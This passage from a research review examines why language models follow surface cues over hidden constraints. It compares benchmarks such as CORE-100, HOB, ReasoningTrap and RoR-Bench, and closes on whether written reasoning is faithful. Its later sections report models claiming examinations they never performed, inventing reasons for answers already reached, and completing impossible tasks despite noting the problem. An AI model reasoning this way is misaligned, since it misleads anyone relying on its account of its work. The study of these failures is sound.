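Log-odds are harder to compare across models, because some models give more extreme probabilities than others. Qwen3-4B has the largest shift in the table and is still the most confident in the wrong answer. Dividing each shift by the model's score for the coffee shop at 10 metres partly corrects for these differences. By this measure, the constraint cancels between 35% and 43% of the preference for walking in all six models that fail. For GPT-OSS-120B, the shift is almost three times the preference.

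The pattern extends to some other cues. In one sweep, the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that doesn't offer the required service. In another, they varied how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase home. The curves with and without the constraint were again correlated, but the constraint usually had a large enough effect to determine the answer. Five of six models chose correctly at every price, and four of six at every distance.

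The scores describe a model's immediate preference, which can differ from the advice it would give a user. GPT-OSS-120B was right on all six phrasings here but only once in ten tries in Opper's test. Opper's test used a distance of 50 metres instead of 100 and required the model to write a reason with its answer. Either difference could explain the gap.

### Right answers from the opposite default

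If the constraint only shifts a preference, a model may answer "drive" because the constraint had a large effect or because the model would probably have answered "drive" without it. BERT's high scores on the entailed pairs in HANS were ambiguous in the same way.

The remedy is also the same. Each question needs a partner in which the cue is still present but the constraint is gone. Li and colleagues then compute two rates. The first, p_A, is how often the model chooses the action that the constraint calls for when the constraint is active. The second, p_R, is how often it chooses that same action when the constraint has been removed. They call the second rate *over-activation*. *Selectivity* is the difference:

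S = p_A − p_R

A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0. A model that always answers "walk" also scores 0. Only a model that changes its answer when the constraint changes can reach 1. A test that includes only questions like the car wash measures only p_A, so a model that always answers "drive" would get a perfect score.

### HOB: 500 prompts and 14 models

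Li and colleagues built two benchmarks on this idea. The earlier one, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts about everyday decisions. The misleading cue is that one option is nearer, faster or cheaper, or has a name that sounds right. The hidden constraint can be that an object must be present, like the car at the car wash, or that the proposed method can't do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot. In other prompts, a precondition isn't met, or the business doesn't offer the service or has already closed.

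Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were recent when the first version of the paper came out. On the 142 basic prompts with an active constraint, the models averaged 84% correct, ranging from 71% for GPT-OSS-120B to 94% for Kimi K2.5. On 141 rewrites without the constraint, the average fell to 74%. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B did better without the constraint, so their errors tend to follow the cue.

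HOB also varied the strength of the cue in 19 scenarios. For example, a car wash might be 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium cue and 84% with the weak cue, and accuracy rose at each step for 12 of the 14 models. Since the right answer stays the same, this is fairly direct evidence that the cue itself influences the answers.

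The comparison between active and removed constraints is less reliable. In one pair, getting the car washed becomes picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday, which changes much more than the constraint. The two prompts in a pair differ in length by ten words on average. The answers were also graded by a language model that could see a description of the constraint. The March version's best-known figure, that no model exceeded 75%, came from a score that required ten right answers out of ten and combined every type of prompt. Li and colleagues no longer regard it as a measure of how well models override a cue.

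### CORE-100: minimal pairs with human ratings

The newer benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ in one fact and by at most two words in length. Five trained annotators rated each version. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version and the preferred action differed between the two versions. Ten models answered every prompt seven times in July 2026. Each answer was a choice between two options, so a simple program could score it.

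| Model | Constraint active (p_A) | Over-activation (p_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
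| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an active constraint, so it would rank first on an ordinary test. But it chose the same action in 18% of its answers when the constraint was absent, and it ranks fourth on selectivity. GPT-5.4 beats GPT-OSS-120B when the constraint is active but falls slightly behind it when the cases without the constraint are also counted.

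The human figures are too favourable, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep in the benchmark. The annotators also had training and written instructions, unlike the people in Opper's poll.

Over-activation was similar for every type of constraint, at 0.19 to 0.28, but the models missed one type much more often than the others. When an object had to be present, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for the other four types. On these presence constraints, GPT-5.4 scored 47%, despite scoring 100% on everything else, and Llama 4 Scout scored 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on them. In one scenario, someone wants new tyres put on their car at a shop across the street, and models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. There are only 16 presence scenarios, but models show the same weakness on HOB, scoring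 62% on presence constraints and at least 82% on the rest.

So the car-wash failure is a specific weakness that some models no longer have, and it is a poor guide to how often these models fail on hidden constraints in general. It is unclear why presence constraints are so hard. One possibility is that people rarely write that a car has to be at the car wash, so training text seldom links the goal to the requirement.

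### Do the models lack the knowledge?

A model could fail the car-wash question because it doesn't know that a car wash needs the car. The evidence is mostly against this. CORE-100 includes a version of each prompt that states the relevant fact. It raised accuracy from 87% to 98% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 80% to 97% for Llama 4 Scout. An irrelevant clause of the same length made almost no difference. The models can therefore use the fact once it is on the page. (Prompts that only told them to think about necessary conditions rarely improved selectivity.)

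In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), three members of the same team, trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations of two of the models whether the constraint was active. The classifiers were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. This is weaker evidence that the models know the constraint than it sounds, because the two versions of a prompt use different words, and a classifier could succeed by detecting the words.

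Their second experiment avoids that problem. They ran a prompt that states the constraint, then copied one layer's activations at its last position into a run of the prompt that leaves the constraint implicit. This raised the log-odds of the right answer over the answer the cue suggests from 1.4 to 7.8 in Qwen3-14B, but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Copying a single layer may not have been enough for GPT-OSS-20B, so the two models don't necessarily fail for different reasons.

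Models sometimes answer wrongly even when the prompt states the constraint. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports results for four models on 500 everyday two-option questions, each with the deciding fact in the prompt. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek-chat 36.4%. At least one of the four failed on 42% of the questions.

Models can also mention a constraint and then disregard it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as igniting a lighter 50 metres under water. Each request was surrounded with numbers that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining the task in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1 did so in 27.1%, and in another 44.0% it noted the problem but completed the task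 anyway. Models that did this could often supply the relevant fact when asked about it without the surrounding task.

The scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already caused a strong model to fail, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has the highest selectivity on CORE-100, scored only 14.4% on this test. The tasks also differ, since CORE-100 includes a workable option alongside the tempting one, whereas a model facing an impossible request has to object to the request itself.

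### Knowing the numbers but choosing by popularity

The clearest evidence that models fail to use what they know comes from a simpler task. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two things by size, with questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" They also asked for each river's length separately. If a model gives lengths that put the rivers in the right order but still picks the wrong river, the error can't come from a lack of knowledge.

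The study used ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The questions asked models to compare pairs of items on ten attributes, including the heights of mountains and the populations of cities. Each pair appeared in six wordings and both orders. On average, every model would have done better by comparing its own numerical estimates for the two items than it did by answering directly. The smallest models were barely above chance on the direct questions.

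Lehmann and colleagues then examined three cues that might explain the direct answers. The first was the order in which the question mentioned the two items. The second was popularity, which they estimated from page views. The third was how closely a name was associated with words such as "longest" rather than "shortest", which they estimated from word embeddings as a stand-in for how often the words occur together.

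Popularity and association are often good guides, because the tallest mountain is famous for being tall. To separate the cues from real knowledge, the researchers selected questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time. Each cue also varied independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right. For each cue, they computed a *risk ratio*:

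risk ratio = P(correct when the cue is right) / P(correct when the cue is wrong)

A ratio of 1 means the cue has no effect. If a model is right 60% of the time when popularity is misleading, a ratio of 1.2 means it is right 72% of the time when popularity helps.

Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured (a ratio of almost 2). The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for association. Having the right numbers gave a ratio of around 1.5 in the largest models and less in the smaller ones. For most small and medium-sized models, the order of two names therefore mattered more than whether the model had the right numbers for them.

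Larger models also used their knowledge more selectively. Lehmann and colleagues compared the answers that followed a model's own numbers with those that followed the cues. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their numbers when the two values were far apart, so that even a rough estimate gives the right order. For these models, the gap between the values was about 0.79 standard deviations larger in the answers that followed the numbers, compared with 0.04 for the 1-billion-parameter models. The larger models relied more on the cues when their numbers were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question.

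Relying on popularity in those cases can be reasonable, because a model that doesn't know a city's population has little other basis for an answer. It is a shortcut only when the model has a better one. This selectivity helps explain why two medium-sized models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, did badly even though they gave more accurate numbers than much larger models. They often followed the cues even when their own numbers contradicted them.

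The comparison of the two kinds of answer is descriptive, and other cues the researchers didn't measure could be involved. The largest models in this study are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is uncertain whether order and popularity have effects this large in the commercial models.

### Models released since July 2026

There seem to be no published car-wash or CORE-100 results for models released since July 2026. The car-wash question is now a poor test because newer models may have been trained on it or can look it up online. One answer on a page hosted by Opper recommends driving and supports this by citing the models known to pass the test. CORE-100's less familiar scenarios would be more informative.

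The nearest evidence comes from engineering. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 12 models, most of them recent, in October 2026. The models had to give several properties of a steel beam after a given load, along with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". In half the problems, the load was large enough to make the beam collapse, so one of the requested values didn't exist. A second set of problems asked about disks spinning too fast to hold together.

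| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 |

Gemini 4 Argon's score on the beams is hard to interpret because the model returned no answer to 15 of them. Opus 5 answered every problem. When Yang and Wang asked it separately for the collapse load or the maximum speed, its answers were accurate enough in all ten cases to identify the impossible designs. In one reply, it said that the load exceeded the collapse load by the relevant measure, but still gave a value for the beam and reported the problem as solved.

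Part of this may be a matter of interpretation. Most of the values requested for a collapsed beam are still valid, so a single status of "solved" is not entirely wrong. The original problems also did not state one assumption about the beam's support, and most of the impossible beams become possible under a different assumption. But even when the researchers stated the assumption, Opus 5 rejected only 4 of 20.

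Yang and Wang gave Opus 5 a new set of 40 impossible designs and asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. It rejected all 40, and it accepted all 40 of the possible designs. These problems have no surface cue comparable to a short distance. Yang and Wang checked whether the size of the load or speed alone revealed the answer, and it didn't. The form of the request changed the outcome. Opus 5 could apply the constraint when asked about it directly, but often failed to act on it when asked about something else.

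## Can an explicit instruction override the default?

An explicit instruction can fail to change a model's answer in three ways. The model may miss the instruction. It may treat the instruction as a mistake and answer a more familiar question instead. Or it may follow only part of the instruction. The remedies differ, because repeating an instruction might help a model that missed it but would do little for one that treated it as a mistake.

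In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these failures apart with ReasoningTrap, a test of 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. Each resembles a well-known problem but has a different solution, so a model that solves the familiar version instead usually gets it wrong.

### Counting only the runs that registered the change

The mathematics problems come from AIME, an American competition, and from the hardest level of MATH500, a standard test set. A language model proposed five variants of each original. A second model and a human annotator discarded those that were invalid, unsolvable or too close to the original, which left 34 of 450 AIME variants and 50 of 650 MATH500 variants. Many changes make a problem trivial. In one original, two runners hold six races, and the task is to find the probability that one of them wins exactly five.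 In a proposed variant, they run a single race, the winner is given, and the task is to find the probability that the winner won exactly one race.

Ordinary accuracy can't show why a model fails on such a problem. Jang and colleagues therefore had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each run and judge whether they reflected the changed condition. Let pₖ be 1 if they did and 0 if not, and let cₖ be 1 if the final answer was right. The adjusted score is

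p-pass@1 = Σ cₖpₖ / Σ pₖ

Suppose a model makes 100 runs and registers the change in 80 of them. If it answers 40 of those 80 correctly, plus 5 of the other 20, its ordinary accuracy is 45% but its adjusted score is 40/80, or 50%. These are some of the adjusted scores, with the paper's error ranges:

| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 59.1 ± 7.8 | 56.0 ± 6.0 | 40.9 ± 4.0 |
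| QwQ-32B | 49.2 ± 6.8 | 47.6 ± 5.9 | 39.1 ± 4.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 45.1 ± 7.0 | 50.5 ± 5.5 | 74.3 ± 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 33.3 ± 6.6 | 34.6 ± 5.6 | 38.3 ± 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 58.6 ± 7.2 | 56.6 ± 5.6 | 70.1 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 50.5 ± 7.5 | 56.4 ± 6.4 | 69.4 ± 4.3 |

These models failed on between a quarter and two thirds of the runs where the judge thought they had noticed the change. If the judge is right, failing to notice the instruction explains only part of the problem.

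Jang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are more rigid than ordinary ones. QwQ-32B, the reasoning counterpart of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scores ten points lower on the AIME items. But the error ranges overlap (51.3 to 66.9 for Qwen2.5 and 42.4 to 56.0 for QwQ), so this pair alone is weak evidence. The drop for Qwen3-32B on the puzzles is far too large to be noise, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shows almost no difference there. This rigidity therefore seems to depend on how developers trained each model.

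The adjusted score may also favour models that write less. The judge is instructed to check whether the opening paragraphs resemble the reference solution, which is not quite the same as checking whether the model registered the condition. Fifteen paragraphs can contain all of a short answer but only the beginning of a long one, so a correct short answer will nearly always count as having registered the change. On ordinary accuracy, QwQ trails Qwen2.5 by only 3 points on the AIME items and leads it on the puzzles, 38% to 30%. Qwen3-32B still does much worse with reasoning on than with it off.

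Some of the answer keys are wrong too. The paper prints six of the mathematics problems as samples, and three are faulty. One asks which values of x make (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equal to 2, and the key accepts x = −1, where the fraction is 0/0. Another uses the digits 1 to 9 once each in (abc − def)/(ghi), with the six digits in the numerator consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value. The key says 1/36, but

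(2·3·5 − 1·4·6) / (7·8·9) = 6/504 = 1/84

is smaller. The third asks for the least value of a sum in which one term can be any number above 1, so no least value exists. A model that solved these problems correctly would lose marks for it. Six samples are too few to estimate how many of the 84 problems have errors, but small differences between models on the mathematics items mean little.

### Where the reasoning returns to the familiar solution

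To study the errors, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with two reference solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered problem. They turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and measured how similar the lists were. The *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. If 12 of 20 paragraphs are closer to it, the ratio is 60%.

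Accuracy hardly changed while the ratio stayed below about 40%, but fell sharply above that. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on. A model can apparently start on the familiar solution and still recover, but it rarely recovers once that solution takes up much of its reasoning.

This doesn't show that the familiar paragraphs cause the error, because a run that solves the original problem will resemble the original solution however it got there. The 40% figure also comes from reading a plot for these problems, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold elsewhere.

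In the classic version of one of the puzzles, a pair of newborn rabbits produces a new pair every month from its second month onwards, as does each pair born later. The number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8). The altered version describes the rabbits as "permanently infertile", so their number never changes.

A model without extended reasoning answered this correctly. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning but dismissed it as trivial. It then decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, which fitted the usual solution, and calculated the Fibonacci sequence.

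Another prompt explicitly stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

### Is the model just correcting a typing error?

These answers are defensible, because people often miscopy questions, and a puzzle that differs from a famous one by a single word may well be a mistake. If most such prompts are mistakes, a model that answers the familiar version will usually give people what they wanted.

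This defence doesn't work well for the Tower of Hanoi prompt, since nobody adds a sentence like that by accident. It is more plausible for the rabbits. We can also test it. If a model restores the familiar version because it suspects an error, assuring it that there is no error should fix most of the failures.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Recitation over Reasoning*. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, most at elementary-school level, and 57 pairs with images. In one original problem, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

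The researchers first gave models the problems alone. They then added a sentence guaranteeing that the problem was correct and asking the model to follow its literal meaning. In a further condition, they also showed the model the original problem with its solution, so that it could see what had changed. Accuracy on the text problems was:

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with guarantee | Altered, with guarantee and solved original |
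|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% | 29% |

Across all the models tested, altering the problem lowered accuracy by an average of 52 points, and adding the guarantee reduced the drop to 47. Showing five other altered problems with their solutions, without the guarantee, raised accuracy by about 10 points on average for the nine models reported in detail. None of these remedies brought any of the nine within 30 points of its score on the original problems.

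Suspected typing errors probably explain some of the failures, such as those behind the 11 points that o1 gained from the guarantee, but not most of them. The models may not have believed the guarantee, since a person who miscopies a problem may also vouch for it. In that case, suspected errors could explain the remaining failures too, but users would have no simple way to convince these models that they mean what they wrote.

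Jang and colleagues had somewhat better results with Qwen3-32B. They tried three hints stating that the problem had no typos and that the model should follow the instructions. The best hint raised the adjusted score from 33% to 45% on the altered AIME problems and from 35% to 47% on the altered MATH500 problems, without lowering it on the original problems.

The guarantee in RoR-Bench also made models read every problem more literally, including those for which the usual reading was right. Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems fell from 82% to 44% when the guarantee was added. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. For example, when a problem asked whether a game was fair, a model would question the definition of fairness and refuse to give a definite answer.

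Models scored lowest on altered problems that have no solution, such as finding an odd ball with an inaccurate balance. No model exceeded 15% on them. With the guarantee and one worked example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 3% to 11%.

These figures come from models of 2024 and early 2025. They are probably out of date for the best current models, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did well on Yang and Wang's impossible designs. But Claude Opus 5 did badly on the same designs, so some recent models still have the problem.

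People also apply a practised method where it doesn't fit, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Neither RoR-Bench nor ReasoningTrap reports how people score on its altered problems, so we can't tell whether the models do worse than people.

### When there is no familiar version to restore

A model can correct a problem back to its familiar version only if one exists. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) removes this possibility by using invented words. A conversation might begin by stating that kitylus are normally atool and that Deraw is a kitylu, and then ask whether Deraw is atool. Each later message adds one fact that supports the conclusion, overturns it or is irrelevant. A program works out the right answer after each message.

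The researchers tested nine models. In the conversations where new information reversed the right answer, Qwen3-32B kept its first answer 48% of the time with reasoning off and 3% with it on. GPT-5.1, run without reasoning, kept its first answer 43% of the time, and Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, did so 40% of the time. The rate was 5% for the larger Gemma-4-31B and 2% for GPT-5-mini.

The task also mattered. In other conversations, where members of a class inherit its properties unless an exception blocks them, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer only 5% of the time, while Gemma-4-E4B kept its 64% of the time.

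Training can't have taught the models that kitylus are atool, so these results don't involve a learned association between particular words. Sadhu and colleagues interpret the results as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for a belief and resist evidence against it. When GPT-5.1 had answered "yes", it was right about 97% of the time if a new message supported that answer, but only 3.5% of the time if the message overturned it. However, a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. The gap could therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes", like BERT's tendency to answer "entailment" on HANS.

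The models usually recognised how new information affected the conclusion, so failing to notice it doesn't seem to be the main cause. After each message, the researchers also asked whether it strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the messages that overturned a "yes", but was right about the conclusion itself after only 20% of them. Llama-3.1-70B correctly labelled 85% and was right about the conclusion after 15%.

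This is less clear evidence than it seems that a model can register information and then not act on it. GPT-5-mini almost never kept its first answer throughout a conversation, so it may have revised too late or changed to the wrong answer. For Qwen3-32B, asking the question about the message before the other one reduced correct labels from 80% to 41%. A correct label may therefore depend on the model having just answered the other question, so it isn't strong evidence that the model had already understood the message.

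### Instructions that go against training conventions

In all these tests, the unusual condition is part of the problem, but an instruction can also ask for an unusual kind of answer. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against conventions common in fine-tuning data. One type asks for ten pieces of advice without lists or separate paragraphs, another for code without comments, and another for answers with a set number of spelling mistakes. Most of these conventions are sensible defaults rather than shortcuts, but the questions test whether a direct request can override them.

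English scores for five of the 22 models show how much depends on the request:

| Model | All eight types | Code without comments | Deliberately wrong answers | Faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 76% | 83% | 79% | 57% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 74% | 84% | 75% | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 54% | 80% | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary version | 40% | 85% | 22% | 35% |
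| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34% | 72% | 0% | 18% |

Leaving out comments was fairly easy even for the weaker models. The requests for deliberately wrong answers were much harder for some of them. In one, the model has to answer ten simple questions and get exactly five right. A model that gets four or six right also fails, so a low score may reflect poor counting as well as a strong habit of answering correctly. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0% on these requests in English and 26% in Chinese, which suggests that it can sometimes give wrong answers when asked.

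The faulty questions contain no unusual instruction. In one, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to say how many they make together in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so the model should point out that none of them is right.

*Inverse IFEval* concludes that reasoning helps models follow unconventional instructions, which seems to contradict ReasoningTrap. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B does better overall than the ordinary version, mostly because it is better at following requests for an unusual answer, such as one with deliberate errors. But on faulty questions it scores only 6%, against 35% for the ordinary version. The smaller Qwen3-30B shows the same pattern, with 11% against 27%. In this family of models, reasoning seems to help when the prompt explicitly asks for an unusual answer and to hurt when the question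 itself departs from what the model expects. That may explain the apparent contradiction, but the explanation is tentative because the ordinary and reasoning versions differ in their training as well as in whether they reason.

### Telling a model to check its assumptions

Users often don't know which unusual condition a model will miss, so a general instruction to be careful would be more useful, if it worked. Li and colleagues tested such instructions on CORE-100, which includes each scenario with and without a hidden constraint. They put one of three instructions before each question: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into the steps or resources it requires.

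They ran each instruction on four models and chose the twelve comparisons in advance. They measured the change in selectivity, the score that compares the two versions.

| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

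Li and colleagues made twelve comparisons, which increased the likelihood that at least one would look significant by chance, so they applied a correction that required stronger evidence for each. Only the +0.041 for DeepSeek R1 remained significant. Without the correction, two harmful effects would also have counted as significant, the −0.056 for GPT-OSS-120B and the −0.044 for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4's result shows that an instruction can do harm that an ordinary test misses. Listing the conditions barely changed its accuracy when the constraint was present, but made it choose the cautious option more often when the constraint was absent. A fourth instruction, which told models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, had a much larger effect of this kind. DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it began to apply constraints that weren't there.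 Li and colleagues left this instruction out of the main comparison because it came close to giving away the contrast they were measuring.

The instruction to list conditions had looked successful on HOB, the team's earlier benchmark, which doesn't use closely matched pairs. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 66% to 75% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51% to 58%. But Llama 4 Scout's gain came from prompts where the constraint had been removed. On prompts with an active constraint, its score fell from 67% to 57%.

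That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.4, whose HOB score improved by more than ten points on both kinds of prompt. HOB counts a prompt as passed only if all ten answers are right, so the instruction may have made GPT-5.4 more consistent without changing its usual choice. The two benchmarks also differ in their scenarios and answer formats. Li and colleagues don't attribute the disagreement to a single cause. They tested only one wording of each instruction, so another wording might still work.

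Stating the missing fact works much better than any of these instructions. When the prompt included it, all ten models on CORE-100 were right at least 95% of the time. This is a less demanding test than selectivity, because it covers only cases in which the constraint is present. Stating the fact also has limited practical use, since a user who knows which fact to add will often know the answer already.

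## Does written reasoning replace the shortcut?

Written reasoning could displace a shortcut because it gives the model something besides the cue to base its answer on. If a model first writes that the car has to be at the car wash, its answer can draw on that sentence as well as on the short distance. This works only if the model writes the step that matters and its answer then depends on that step.

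### Three kinds of thought-skipping

In the simplest case, the model answers at once. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B to reason step by step about a cancer patient who developed tinnitus after chemotherapy, but its visible reply was a single letter.

A model can also leave out a step within a chain of thought. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition. The task was to find every n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The model found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but the reply contains no such examination.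 Its final answer, n = 1, is correct.

Finally, a model can write reasons for an answer it has already reached, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls *post-hoc reasoning*. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared hemispheres and correctly said no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often incorrectly said no again, arguing that "south" means little for places on different continents. In 200 tries at each question, it said no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

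Asking for written reasoning can stop a model from answering at once, but it won't necessarily supply a missing step or change an answer the model has already reached.

### Skipping a step is not always a mistake

People who are good at algebra routinely skip steps. To solve A·B·x·C − D/F = 0, a beginner might move one term per line, while an expert moves D/F to the other side and then divides by A, B and C at once. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to do the same.

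The researchers first trained each model on full solutions, with the number of steps stated in the question. They then asked it to solve the training problems in fewer steps, kept the shorter solutions that were still correct, added these to the full ones and trained again. At first, Llama 2 7B got 8% of the algebra problems right when it had to leave out one step. After five rounds of this, more than 90% of its shortened solutions were correct.

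To see what the models had learned, the researchers trained new copies on the mixed solutions without stating a number of steps. Llama 2 7B compared as follows with a copy trained only on full solutions:

| Test | Accuracy, full solutions | Accuracy, mixed solutions | Average steps, full → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, as in training | 99.9% | 99.8% | 3.2 → 2.4 |
| Algebra, longer problems | 85.9% | 90.7% | 4.8 → 4.1 |
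| Algebra, much longer problems | 7.9% | 8.1% | 11.6 → 10.9 |
| Following turns, much longer problems | 42.0% | 51.8% | 19.4 → 19.5 |

On the algebra, the model skipped steps without doing worse. The gain on following turns is harder to attribute to skipping, because the model wrote as many steps as before.

Skipping a step is therefore a fault only if writing it out would have changed the answer. By that standard, leaving out the proof did not harm Claude's answer, though it would mislead anyone who relied on the argument.

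### Reasons that fit the answer

The Ajay River question comes from a set of 4,834 question pairs that Arcuschin and colleagues put to 15 models. Each pair makes the same comparison in both orders, so the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other. The models answered each question ten times, writing out their reasoning before each answer.

A model that answers yes to both questions might be guessing. The researchers therefore counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of that type, and its errors in the pair had to follow that lean. The surface cue here is the form of the question.

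GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in 13.5% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 7.4%. Reasoning models did much better, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 1.84% without extended reasoning to 0.04%, or two pairs, with a small reasoning budget.

The model's rate rose slightly with a much larger budget. On some questions, it declined to answer for lack of information when it had a small budget, but invented reasons for a yes or a no when it had a larger one.

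The pattern doesn't prove that the answer came first. A question's wording could affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts could then determine the answer. In the typical model, the facts changed but the argument didn't in 52% of the flagged pairs, which fits this explanation. In another 18%, the model cited the same facts in both replies but argued differently, which recall can't explain. The researchers also estimate that about 2% of their question pairs are still ambiguous. This is more than the share flagged for the best models, so the pairs flagged for those models may not be rationalisation.

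To study missing steps in mathematics, the researchers used 215 Putnam problems and examined only solutions with the right final answer. Another model flagged steps that were clearly illogical and important to the argument, and that the solution never acknowledged as illogical. The researchers then checked the flagged solutions by hand. When they later showed DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the steps each had written, in a fresh conversation, both models classed the same steps as illogical.

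So the models could detect the error, but this doesn't show that they detected it while writing. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar gap on Yang and Wang's steel beams, where it judged the limit correctly only when asked directly. Reasoning models had fewer of these illogical steps than their ordinary counterparts. But training that rewards only the final answer doesn't penalize a bad step that leads to a good answer.

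### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty tried to measure directly whether answers depend on the written steps. They had 16 models write out their reasoning on up to six tasks. They then split the reasoning into sentences and deleted one sentence at a time. After each deletion, the model saw the question with the remaining sentences and answered again.

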